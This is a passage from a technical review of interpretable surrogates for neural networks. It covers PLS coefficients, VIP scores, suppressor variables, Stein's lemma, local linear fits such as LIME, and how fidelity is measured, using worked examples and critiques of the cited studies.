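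Adding components also makes the weights harder to interpret. In the iron ore data, the first, third and fifth components had their weight concentrated on recognisable emission lines, above all a silicon line at 288.1 nanometres, which makes sense because the plant's process separates iron from silica. By the seventh component, the weights oscillated at wavelengths with no emission line, and after the eleventh, Sun and colleagues saw mostly background and noise. The late components contributed little to the predictions, yet thirteen components still performed best on the validation set. Stopping at five would give a cleaner chart, but the chart would explain a different and less accurate PLS model.

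Sparse versions of PLS shorten the list by setting small weights to zero. In the method of Alsouki and colleagues, the user chooses what share of the inputs to drop. Dropping one of the two inputs in the example would correctly leave x₁, because its covariance with the target is 1 and the other's is 0.9. With noisy data and a correlation of 0.99, the choice between them would be nearly random, and the chart would look equally clean whichever input was kept.

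### VIP scores

Chemists often rank inputs by variable importance in projection (VIP) instead of by their coefficients. The VIP score of input j is

VIPⱼ = √( p × Σₐ wⱼₐ² SSYₐ / Σₐ SSYₐ )

where p is the number of inputs, wⱼₐ is the weight of input j in component a, and SSYₐ is the part of the target's sum of squares that component a explains. An input scores highly if it has large weights in the components that explain most of the target. The squares of the scores average 1, and by convention an input that scores above 1 is important. Mendez and colleagues point out that this cut-off has no statistical justification, and they prefer the coefficients with intervals.

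When the aim is to find out what a model depends on, a more serious objection is that VIP ignores cancellation between components, because it squares the weights before adding them. With two components in the example above, the coefficients are exactly 1 and 0, but the VIP scores are 1.05 and 0.95. The first component explains nearly all of the target and gives x₂ a large weight, so x₂ keeps a high score even though the second component cancels its effect. Squaring also loses the sign of each effect.

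Different importance measures for the same PLS model can also disagree on real data, though usually less sharply. *Spectral Model eXplainer* applied four of them to a PLS model that separates fertile from less fertile Brazilian soils by X-ray fluorescence. All four ranked calcium first, followed by manganese, silicon and iron in different orders. VIP ranked iron second, permutation importance (the growth in error when an input is shuffled) ranked silicon second, and the other two ranked manganese second. The top ten wavelengths by VIP all belonged to calcium or iron. A soil scientist could trust the calcium result here, but shouldn't rely on which element came second.

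### Large weights on inputs that carry no signal

Weights can mislead even when the linear model is exactly right, not only when fitting stops too early. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case with two sensors on a patient's head. The first records the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d. The second records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, s = x₁ − x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although it records none of the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

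A suppressor can get a larger weight than the variable that carries the signal. In another example, Haufe and colleagues simulate two classes whose averages differ on the first channel and are identical on the second. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

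Akulich and colleagues list a broad fluorescent background among the usual problems with Raman measurements. A wavelength that records only this background is useful for subtracting it from the wavelengths that carry chemical information, so a good model may give that wavelength a large negative weight. A chemist reading the coefficients might then mistakenly look for a compound that absorbs or scatters there.

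Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call a pattern, which records how strongly the model's output shows up in each input. For a model with a single output ŷ, it is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the heartbeat example, ŷ = s, which is uncorrelated with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). Weights and patterns are proportional if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is never true of spectra. Converting weights to patterns is now routine in brain imaging. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses the conversion to decide which connections between brain regions are related to behaviour, and justifies it with much the same two-input example.

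Later work by Haufe's collaborators extends the criticism to other ways of explaining models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many popular methods do poorly when suppressors are present. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out why for two inputs whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only the first input is related to the class, but the best classifier has weights in the ratio

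w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

With the illustrative noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the useless input has the larger weight once the correlation passes about 0.79. Permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which average the prediction as one input varies, also give the second input a role whenever c isn't zero, while the pattern gives it none. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that several common techniques for explaining networks return the weight vector when the network is linear, so they have the same problem.

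Whether the weight on the heartbeat sensor is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and by that definition the weight is a mistake. But for someone who wants to know what the model depends on, the weight is correct and the pattern is wrong, because raising that sensor's reading by one unit lowers the output by one unit. If a network has learned x₁ − x₂, a faithful surrogate has to include x₂.

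For ordinary least squares, Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) equals Cov(xⱼ, y), as Haufe and colleagues note. The pattern of an outcome model is therefore, up to a constant, the covariance of each input with the label, which can be computed without fitting a model. For a mimic, the pattern is the covariance of each input with the network's output. This does describe the network, but an input can covary with the output only because it is correlated with another input that the network uses.

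*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs around a single case and then uses nearby training data to convert the linear model's weights into a pattern. The conversion uses the linear model's output instead of the label, because using the label would explain the task and not the network. In their test, the classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ is pure interference that also contaminates the other two inputs. Standard local methods give x₃ substantial importance, and PatternLocal reduces it almost to zero. Gjølbye and colleagues count this as removing a false positive, which is correct with respect to the label. But x₃ appears twice in the classifier's formula, so an auditor would be misinformed if told that the classifier doesn't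 use it.

The following table shows the three readings for both small examples. In the second example, s and d are independent, each with variance 1, and the target is s. Each pattern is scaled so that its first entry is 1.

| Example | Components | Coefficients | VIP scores | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target x₁, inputs correlated at 0.9 | 1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 1.05, 0.95 | 1, 0.99 |
| Target x₁, inputs correlated at 0.9 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1.05, 0.95 | 1, 0.90 |
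| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 1.41, 0 | 1, 0.50 |
| x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d | 2 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the first example, the second component removes an input that the target doesn't depend on, and in the second example it adds one that is needed to recover the target. So neither few nor many components is the cautious choice. With two components, the coefficients correctly show how to compute the target from the inputs, and the pattern correctly shows which inputs vary with the target. With one component, the coefficients are wrong in both examples and the pattern is wrong in the second.

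Whether to read the coefficients or the pattern depends on the task. An engineer deciding which wavelengths a cheaper spectrometer must record needs the coefficients, because leaving out the background channel would make the predictions worse. A chemist who wants to know which wavelengths respond to a substance needs the pattern.

The algebra shows that suppressors can distort weights, but it is less clear how much they do so in practice. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* tested this on brain scans of 17 people. Locations that shared more noise with others got higher weights in a classifier, and the effect was consistent across people. But the average rank correlation was only 0.045, so the weights mostly reflected something else. The result may not carry over to spectra, where a drifting background can affect hundreds of neighbouring wavelengths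 at once.

### PLS and networks on the same data

Few studies compare what PLS and a network rely on when both learn from the same data, and the most detailed is by Mendez and colleagues. They used urine samples from 43 people with gastric cancer and 40 healthy people, with 52 metabolites left after quality checks. The PLS model had two components, and the network had one hidden layer with two nodes. On held-out samples, the two models told patients from controls about equally well, with an area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) of 0.89 for PLS and 0.90 for the network.

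To get one number per metabolite from the network, Mendez and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path from input to output and added up the products. These sums had a correlation of 0.85 with the PLS coefficients. PLS had 23 significant metabolites and the network had 25, and 17 were significant in both. Two measures that ignore signs, VIP for PLS and another for the network, had a correlation of 0.75. By the usual cut-offs for these measures, 12 metabolites were important in both models and another 12 in only one.

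This is fairly good agreement, as one would expect from a tiny network that predicts no better than a linear model. PLS would still be a poor guide to individual metabolites. Of the 23 that a reader would pick out from the PLS coefficients, 6 were not significant in the network, and the reader would miss 8 that were. Mendez and colleagues think these differences are probably false discoveries from a small sample. They may be right, but the study can't rule out that the two models use some different metabolites.

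The correlation of 0.85 probably also overstates how closely PLS matches the network. Multiplying weights along the paths gives exact coefficients only if every node is linear, and the nodes in Mendez and colleagues' network were not. The measure leaves out the curve that each node applies, so it compares PLS with a linear version of the network. Mendez and colleagues also take the agreement as evidence that their measures of the network are valid. This assumes that the network should resemble PLS, but someone using PLS to explain the network would want to find out whether it does.

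*Spectral Model eXplainer* trained PLS and a network with two hidden layers on eight real datasets, but it shows their rankings side by side only for artificial spectra. Its method divides the spectrum into zones, replaces the values in one zone with typical ones for some of the samples, and records how far the predictions move. The artificial spectra had one peak that differed greatly between two classes, a second that differed less, and a third that hardly differed. Both models classified every test spectrum correctly, and their six highest-ranked conditions were the same and in the same order. But the scores differed in a way the rankings don't show. The best condition on the second peak scored about 21 per cent of the top score for PLS and about 4 per cent for the network. The two models' scores are on different scales, so this gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the network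 relying mainly on the first peak and making little use of the second.

PLS classified more test samples correctly than the network on five of the eight real datasets, tied on two and lost narrowly on one. The researchers limited the networks to ten rounds of training to avoid overfitting, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better, but they matter for explanation. On a set of 50 sediment samples, PLS classified every test sample correctly, while the network put all of them in the same class. The PLS coefficients would have given a chemically plausible account of how to tell the sediments apart, but the network wasn't telling them apart. The researchers sensibly conclude that analysts should check a model's accuracy before explaining it.

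Sun and colleagues compared PLS with a network with one hidden layer on the iron ore data. Their accuracy was again nearly equal, with a typical test error over 100 random splits of 1.15 percentage points of iron content for PLS and 1.12 for the network. Sun and colleagues also plotted the input weights of individual PLS components beside those of individual hidden nodes. The leading components had clear peaks at emission lines. One node had some weight on silicon and another on calcium, but in general they could hardly distinguish the network's weights at the emission lines from those in the background. They conclude that the network wrongly gives weight to noise.

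The plots do not fully support that conclusion. Training starts from random weights and tends to change them little for combinations of inputs that barely vary in the data, so some of the visible noise may have almost no effect on predictions. Noise in one node can also cancel noise in another. A fairer comparison would add up the effect of each wavelength across the whole network, as Mendez and colleagues tried to do. The plots do show that reading the PLS components does not reveal what the hidden nodes compute.

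All three studies compare networks with PLS models fitted to the outcome, not to the network's outputs. Agreement was fairly high for a network with two hidden nodes and 52 inputs, but the convolutional networks discussed earlier differed clearly from PLS on one substance.

### Networks with PLS built in

Some designs combine PLS and a network in one predictor. They are easy to confuse with using PLS to explain a network, because their authors also present them as interpretable. Such combinations go back at least to 1995, when the chemist Rasmus Bro used PLS in training a network with a single hidden node.

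PLS takes weighted sums of the inputs and then a weighted sum of those, which is also what a network with one hidden layer does if its nodes are linear. Sun and colleagues' method, PLSaoNET, uses this to give the network a better start than random weights. It first fits PLS and chooses the number of components on validation data. The network gets one hidden node per component, with the PLS weights as its starting weights. Each node then applies a nonlinear function, so the old output weights no longer fit, and the method finds new ones by regressing the target on the nodes' outputs. Ordinary network training can then change every weight.

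On the iron ore data, the new method's test error averaged 1.06 percentage points over the 100 splits, against 1.12 for the randomly started network and 1.15 for PLS. All three averages exceed the limit of 1 point that Sun and colleagues give for controlling the plant. It is hard to say how much of this modest gain comes from PLS, because the new method also draws its training batches evenly from low, middle and high iron contents, which the paper introduces as a separate improvement.

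In this design, the predictor starts from the PLS model, and training then changes it. Sun and colleagues found that several nodes kept their strong weight on silicon, but the first node changed considerably and put more weight on calcium. The original PLS coefficients therefore describe the network as it was before training. To get a linear account of the trained network, an analyst would have to fit a new PLS model to its outputs.

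## What the coefficients of a linear fit measure in a nonlinear network

A linear fit gives each input one coefficient, but in a nonlinear network the effect of an input changes from case to case, so the coefficient can only summarize many different effects. The best argument for explaining a network with a linear model is that the coefficient is the plain average of those effects if the inputs follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution and the model is fitted to the network's outputs.

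### The average slope

At any one case, the network has a slope for each input, which is the rate at which f(x) changes as that input rises and the others stay fixed. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes, S the covariance matrix of the inputs, and E an average over all cases. For jointly normal inputs, a result known as Stein's lemma, after the statistician Charles Stein, gives

Cov(x, f(x)) = S E[∇f(x)]

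On a large sample the least-squares coefficients are S⁻¹Cov(x, f(x)), so S cancels and

b = E[∇f(x)]

The proof for a single standard normal input uses the fact that the normal density φ satisfies xφ(x) = −φ′(x). Substituting this into the integral of x f(x) φ(x) and integrating by parts moves the derivative from φ to f, which leaves the average of f′(x). The proof also works for a network built from max(0, ·) nodes, because its function has kinks but no jumps.

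If the inputs are normally distributed, a linear mimic gives any input the network ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling error, because the network's slope for that input is zero everywhere. This holds even when the ignored input is closely correlated with one the network uses. An outcome model can give the ignored input a nonzero coefficient, because its coefficients are the average slopes of the true relationship between the inputs and the label.

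Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use the lemma to compute the best linear fit straight from a network's weights, without running the network on any data. For one hidden layer of max(0, ·) nodes, the result comes to

b = Σ vₖ pₖ wₖ

where wₖ holds the input weights of node k, vₖ is its output weight, and pₖ is the share of cases in which the node is active. Mendez and colleagues' measure, which multiplied the weights along each path and added up the products, is the same sum without pₖ. It gives a node that is almost never active as much say as one that is always active.

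Belrose and Rigg also tested whether a linear fit finds anything the network depends on. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and fitted a linear model to its ten outputs. They then erased from every image the directions that the linear model used. Erasing the top four cut the network's accuracy to below 50 per cent. Erasing all ten reduced it to near chance, although a person could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the linear fit had found directions the network depends on. It is weaker evidence about average slopes, because Belrose and Rigg modelled the images as a mixture of ten normal distributions, one per digit, and in a mixture the coefficients also depend on the differences between the digits' average images.

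### A curve applied to one weighted sum

The case for a linear fit is stronger still when the network computes a single weighted sum and bends it, so that f(x) = g(w·x) for some curve g. By the chain rule, the slopes at each case are g′(w·x) times w. Averaging them gives

b = k w, with k = E[g′(w·x)]

The ratios between the linear fit's coefficients are exactly right, even though the fit gets the network's outputs wrong wherever g bends. The statistician David Brillinger published this result in 1983. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) gives a plain modern version, in which ordinary regression on normally distributed inputs recovers the direction of w without estimating g.

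*Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) points out that the inputs need only be elliptically symmetric, which allows heavier tails than the normal distribution has. The constant k must be nonzero, and it always is if g only rises or only falls. If g(u) = u² and the inputs average zero, k is zero and so is every coefficient.

An analyst can check whether a network's output f(x) depends only on the weighted sum b·x by plotting one against the other. A plot of labels would show scatter from noise, but a network always gives the same output for the same input, so any vertical scatter means that the output depends on something besides that sum.

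PLS also recovers w up to a constant, as Naik and Tsai (2000) proved in *Partial least squares estimator for single‐index models*. In their simulations, it outperformed sliced inverse regression when the inputs were highly collinear. *PLS regression algorithms in the presence of nonlinearity* (Cook and Forzani, 2021) shows that when the relationship is curved, PLS can still reduce many inputs to a few components, but the linear prediction from those components no longer works.

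But PLS with too few components can give weight to an input that the network ignores. The algorithm uses the target only through its covariances with the inputs, and by Stein's lemma these are the same for the network as for the linear function whose coefficients are the network's average slopes. PLS fitted to the network therefore gives the same coefficients as PLS fitted to that linear function with the same number of components.

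### How Polson, Sokolov and Xu use the result

Polson, Sokolov and Xu (2021), in *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares*, build a predictor in two steps. They run PLS to find the weighted sums, then train a deep network to predict the output from those sums. Because of Brillinger's theorem, they expect PLS to find the right sums even though the relationship the network later learns is curved.

Their simulations support the theorem where it applies. They generated 50 cases with 20 inputs from a single weighted sum passed through either max(0, ·) or the S-shaped tanh curve. The regression coefficients were roughly proportional to the true weights, and smoothing the outputs against the fitted sum recovered each curve's shape, with some noise. In a harder test, the output was log|1 + x₁ + 2x₂| plus noise, and two further inputs had no effect on it. PLS gave coefficients of 0.138, 0.216, 0.034 and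 0.003. Polson and colleagues describe these as proportional to the true values. The order is right, but the second coefficient is only 1.6 times the first when it should be twice as large. The curve falls and then rises, which makes k small and gives sampling error more influence.

They also state a theorem that ordinary regression, applied one layer at a time, recovers the weights of every layer of a deep network up to scale. The theorem is wrong as stated. Take a network with two hidden nodes, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and two outputs, their sum and their difference. With normal inputs, the regression gives (½, ½) for one output and (½, −½) for the other, while the nodes' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The proof treats each set of coefficients as a multiple of one node's weights, but in general it is a mixture of all the nodes' weights. The next round of regression also wouldn't have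 normal inputs, because it would use the nodes' outputs, which are never negative.

Polson and colleagues at least tried to meet the normality condition on real data. They had 11 chemical measurements for each of 4,898 wines, and took logarithms or square roots where needed to make each histogram look roughly normal. But they then added the squares and products of the measurements, for 77 inputs in all, and the square of a normal variable is far from normal. They trained a network on these inputs to predict quality ratings, then fitted regressions to the values in its last hidden layer. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.889 to 0.885. This was an easy test, because the last layer of a standard classifier already takes weighted sums of those values. The coefficients also apply to 16 hidden nodes rather than to the chemical measurements, so they don't show how acidity or sugar relates to the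 predicted rating.

### When the inputs are not normal

Insurance data can't meet the condition, since age bands and vehicle types are categories. Many other inputs are skewed. Suppose the network computes x² and its one input follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. The network's average slope is 2, but the linear fit's coefficient is 4.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, explains what the coefficient measures in such cases. With one input it is still an average of slopes, but a weighted one. The weight at a value t is

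E[x − E[x] | x > t] P(x > t) / Var(x)

The weight that a linear fit gives to the network's slope at each input value is largest at the mean and falls to zero at both ends of the range. For a normally distributed input, the weight equals the probability density, so the coefficient is the plain average of the slope, as Stein's lemma states. For an exponentially distributed input with mean 1, the weight at t is t e^(−t), which gives high values more weight than a plain average would. A function such as x² is steeper there, so its coefficient is larger than its average slope.

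With several inputs, the result depends on how they relate to one another. If the average of x₁ is a linear function of the other inputs, its coefficient is again a weighted average of the network's slopes, with no negative weights. Groups of cases in which x₁ varies more count for more. If the relationship is curved, the average shrinks and an extra term appears:

Cov(f, Δ) / (E[Var(x₁ | other inputs)] + Var(Δ))

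where Δ is the part of the relationship between x₁ and the other inputs that a straight line misses.

The extra term can reverse an explanation. Let x₂ be standard normal, let x₁ equal x₂² plus noise of variance 0.1, and let the network compute x₂², ignoring x₁. The linear fit has coefficients (0.95, 0) and an R² of 0.95, so its only nonzero coefficient is on the input the network ignores. Analysts create this kind of dependence between inputs whenever they put a variable and its square in the same table. Kunievsky advises researchers to look at how the inputs relate to one another before looking at how they relate to the outcome, and the advice also applies to explaining a network.

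Stein's lemma has other versions for inputs that aren't normal, and *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) proposes building estimators from them. These versions replace x in the covariance with a function of the inputs' probability density, so the analyst has to know or estimate that density. An analyst who has the network itself can more easily compute its slopes at every case and average them. This gives the average slope for any distribution of inputs and also shows how much the slopes vary.

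### Two inputs that vanish

Even with perfectly normal inputs, an average slope can hide most of what a network does. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent standard normal inputs, and let the network compute

f = 3x₁ + x₂x₃

Suppose a network computes f = 3x₁ + x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its slopes are (3, x₃, x₂), and since x₂ and x₃ average zero, the linear fit has coefficients (3, 0, 0). The variance of f is 9 + 1 = 10, of which the fit explains 9, so R² is 0.90. That is a good fit by the usual standards, and a reader would conclude that the network uses only x₁.

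The network uses all three inputs. When x₃ = 2, raising x₂ by one unit raises the output by 2, and when x₃ = −2, it lowers the output by 2. These effects are large but cancel on average. More data won't help, because (3, 0, 0) is the correct linear fit. PLS won't help either, because x₂ and x₃ have zero covariance with the output and get zero weight in every component. So under normal inputs, a nonzero coefficient is evidence that the network uses an input, but a zero coefficient is not evidence that it doesn't.

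The coefficients also depend on the data used for the fit. If x₃ averages 1 instead of 0, the linear fit to the same network has coefficients (3, 1, 0). If an insurer fitted a linear mimic on one portfolio and refitted it after taking over another, a new input could appear in the explanation even though the network had not changed.

Adding squares and products to the regression would solve the example, and it works surprisingly well on a real network. On MNIST, Belrose and Rigg found that quadratic fits explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs at the end of training. The share of variance that the linear fit left unexplained began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's unexplained share hardly changed. They think this happened because the network began to rely on relationships between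 pairs of pixels. If so, a linear fit describes a partly trained network better than a fully trained one.

A quadratic fit is hard to read, though, because it has so many terms. With 784 pixels it has 307,720 squares and products, and with the 1,562 wavelengths in the fuel study by Akulich and colleagues it would have about 1.2 million. Belrose and Rigg deal with this by plotting the few combinations of pixels that contribute most. This suits images, where a reader can recognise the shape of a 3, but it is less clear how a chemist or an actuary would use such a plot.

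### Fitting one line per case

The natural reply is that nobody needs one line for the whole network. A smooth function looks straight from close up, so an analyst can fit a separate linear model near each case that needs explaining. LIME is the best-known way to do this, and Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set out the recipe that it shares with several similar methods:

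1. Generate many artificial cases around the case x.
2. Run the network on each artificial case z to get f(z).
3. Give each z a weight π(z) that falls with its distance from x.
4. Fit a simple model g by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

In the example, if the analyst draws neighbours of the case (0, 2, −1) from a normal distribution centred on it, the local coefficients are (3, −1, 2), so the two missing inputs now have nonzero coefficients. Stein's lemma holds exactly here because the analyst chose a normal distribution. But the artificial cases may be unlike anything in the real data.

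The width of the neighbourhood can change the sign of a local coefficient. Suppose a network computes x³ − 3x and an analyst explains its output at x = 0 by fitting a line to neighbours drawn from a normal distribution centred there, with standard deviation d. The coefficient is 3d² − 3, which is −2.25 when d is 0.5 and 9 when d is 2, so its sign depends on a setting that the reader of the explanation may never see. Poyiadzi and colleagues found the same sign change in a neural network trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, where the coefficient of one input was positive in the widest neighbourhood and negative in the narrower ones.

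They describe the choice as a trade-off between fidelity, complexity (the size of the readable model) and coverage (the size of the region it is meant to describe). An analyst can usually improve one only by giving up some of another. In their test on a medical dataset, shrinking the region raised fidelity and allowed models with fewer inputs.

In the three-input example, the typical error of the local fit is d², so halving the width d cuts the error to a quarter. But halving the radius of a ball cuts its volume to an eighth with three inputs, and to 1/8,192 with 13. With many inputs, a region small enough for a linear fit to be accurate may contain no real case except the one being explained. Poyiadzi and colleagues concede that an explanation fitted to such a small region would probably not be much use. They suggest fitting the model at a range of widths and showing the user how the coefficients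 change, which is sensible but gives the user more to read.

### From many local fits to a few

A thousand policyholders would need a thousand local models, too many for anyone to read as an account of the network. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, noticed that many local models are interchangeable, because a line fitted near one case often works for others. Their method generates a few hundred local models, then builds a small set by adding one at a time. It chooses whichever model most lowers the average error or, alternatively, most raises the share of cases for which at least one chosen model comes within a set tolerance of the network's output. They call this share coverage, but Poyiadzi and colleagues use that term for a measure of a region rather than a count of cases.

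They tried it on 12 datasets with several kinds of black box, including neural networks. In the results they highlight, five models did as well on new cases as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. On data they had built from four clusters, each with its own linear rule, the method recovered the four rules well. On simulated particle collisions, four models were enough to give an explanation consistent with physical theory, for example that wider jets of particles tend to come from gluons rather than quarks.

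For a neural network trained on Adult, a set of census records, one global linear model followed the network more closely on new cases than even the full set of local models did. Yet it came within tolerance for only about 60 per cent of cases, fewer than the local models covered. The local models probably followed the network less closely because the method uses the local model of the most similar training case for each new case. A bad match can produce a large error, which a global model avoids because it needs no matching.

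Coverage of this kind is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because a case counts as explained if any of the chosen models gives nearly the right output there, even if that model's coefficients are wrong. For example, if the network computes 3x₁ + x₂x₃, the model 3x₁ gives exactly the right output at a case with x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 2, but the model's coefficient for x₂ is 0 and the network's slope there is 2. With more models to choose from, there will be more such chance matches. Cases that share a model also need not be near each other, as Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge, so a reader can end up with five formulas and no simple rule for which one applies to a given case.

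### Curved local fits

The other way to improve on local linear fits is to use a model that can bend. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a sum of hinges and products of hinges. A hinge is a function such as max(0, x − t), which is flat up to a point t and sloped after it. The paper also draws the artificial cases from a ball around the input being explained, whereas LIME samples widely and then reweights the cases. This way of sampling comes from LEMON, an earlier method that fits an ordinary linear model to the sampled cases.

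Across five datasets, three kinds of black box and six widths, their typical error was on average 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. The comparison with LEMON is more informative because it isolates the effect of the curves. LIME's errors at large widths are suspiciously high. For the neural network on the breast cancer data, LIME's error reached 0.985 on a probability scale, where always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. Much of that gap probably comes from fitting LIME on one set of points and scoring it on another.

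Averaged over the datasets and widths, the curved fits had about 23 per cent less error than LEMON on the neural network and about 47 per cent less on the random forest. LEMON was better in two of the 30 neural network comparisons. Width still affected the error more than curvature did. At the narrowest setting, the curved fits' error on the neural network ranged from 0.001 to 0.085 across the datasets. At LIME's default width, which Shrestha and colleagues say is too large to count as local, it ranged from 0.139 to 0.308. At that width, the curved fits' predicted probabilities were typically off by 14 to 31 percentage points, so even they described the network poorly.

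Curves also make the explanation harder to report. Shrestha and colleagues take the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and then aggregate the contributions by input. If that means adding them up, it can undo the whole improvement. Hinges can reproduce x₂x₃ exactly, as

max(0, x₂)max(0, x₃) − max(0, x₂)max(0, −x₃) − max(0, −x₂)max(0, x₃) + max(0, −x₂)max(0, −x₃)

The four coefficients are 1, −1, −1 and 1. They add up to zero, so x₂ and x₃ would again drop out of the explanation, even though this model fits the network perfectly. A reader needs to see the curves, or at least the separate terms.

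How much coverage an analyst can give up depends on who will use the explanation. A driver who wants to know why their premium is high needs a model that holds for them and for modest changes, such as a cheaper car. A supervisor deciding whether to approve the pricing needs to know how the network treats every driver, including those for whom nobody has fitted a local model.

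## Measuring how closely the readable model follows the network

A surrogate's outputs will differ somewhat from the network's, whether an analyst fits one linear model to the whole network or a separate one near each case. How strongly a high fidelity score supports an explanation depends on which inputs the analyst scored and which other models would have scored equally high, though people often offer such a score as proof that the explanation is good.

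### R² and the agreement rate

When the network predicts a number, fidelity is usually R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

fidelity = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the network's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives f̄ scores 0. The formula for accuracy is the same with the labels in place of f(x) and their average in place of f̄. Papers call both numbers R², so a reader has to check what the surrogate's outputs were compared with.

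For a classifier, fidelity is usually the agreement rate, the share of cases in which both models pick the same class. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used half of each dataset to train the network, 30 per cent to fit the surrogate and 10 per cent to tune it, then measured agreement on the last 10 per cent. Held-out cases are essential because a deep decision tree, or a regression with more inputs than rows, can memorise the network's outputs on the data used to fit it.

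High agreement is easy to achieve when one class dominates. Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make a network treat racial groups alike when predicting whether law students would pass the bar exam. When they reduced the gap between groups to about one percentage point, the network predicted a pass for over 99 per cent of students. A surrogate that always predicted a pass would agree with that network more than 99 per cent of the time. The agreement rate also ignores how confident the network is, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as a pass.

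Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, deals with both problems by comparing probabilities and scoring the surrogate against a stated rival:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here D is the average squared gap between two models' outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and r is the reference predictor. If r always gives the network's average output, skill equals R². An analyst can also choose a reference that is harder to beat, such as an outcome model. Skill then shows whether a mimic follows the network more closely than a model fitted without using the network.

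There is no agreed minimum for fidelity, and Burger argues that no threshold can be universal because the acceptable error depends on the application and the consequences of a mistake. R² is also a poor measure for setting a threshold, because it depends on how much the network's predictions vary. Suppose a surrogate's predictions typically differ from those of an insurer's network by $1,000. If the network's predictions have a standard deviation of $10,000, fidelity is 0.99, but on a more uniform portfolio with a standard deviation of $2,000 it is 0.75, even though customers in both portfolios get equally good explanations. Reporting the typical gap in dollars along with R² helps the reader judge whether the gap is small enough.

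### Fidelity and accuracy on four datasets

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, measured both fidelity and accuracy on four datasets. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network with two or three hidden layers and fitted two linear regressions, one to the labels and one to the network's outputs. Three datasets contain real data on medical insurance costs, concrete strength, and California house values from the 1990 census. The fourth is artificial, with y = x sin(x) plus noise for x between −4 and 4.

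All the figures below are R². The last column divides the outcome model's accuracy by the network's.

| Dataset | Outcome model's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Mimic's accuracy | Mimic's fidelity | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| California housing | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
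| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Eshbaugh's tables for the insurance data give the mimic's accuracy as 0.78, both for a single run and as an average over five runs. The linear model fitted to the labels also has an accuracy of 0.78. The paper's discussion instead puts the mimic's accuracy at 0.67. Since the mimic's fidelity is 0.92, this would mean that it follows the network closely but predicts costs much worse than an ordinary regression. The discussion's exact figure, 0.6659, is identical to the fidelity listed for concrete, so it is probably a copying error.

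The algebra of least squares also counts against the 0.67 figure. The two linear fits differ only by the linear trend in the network's residuals, so on shared rows the mimic's accuracy is lower than the outcome model's by exactly the share of label variance in that trend. If the mimic's accuracy is 0.67, the gap is about 0.12. The network's error is only 0.13 of the label variance, so nearly nine-tenths of it would have to be linear in the inputs. Eshbaugh could then have raised the network's accuracy from 0.87 to over 0.98 just by adding a linear regression to it. The figures would also require the network's predictions to vary at least 1.4 times as much as the labels, whereas predictions normally vary less.

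The negative scores for the artificial curve show that Eshbaugh scored the models on held-out rows, because a least-squares fit with an intercept can't score below zero on its own data. The algebra holds only approximately on held-out rows. Even so, a shortfall of 0.12 would require a badly fitted network or a large difference between the fitting and scoring rows, and would not be a general property of mimics. The tables' figures give a shortfall of about 0.0001 on insurance and 0.01 on concrete and housing, as expected from networks that have learned the linear trends well.

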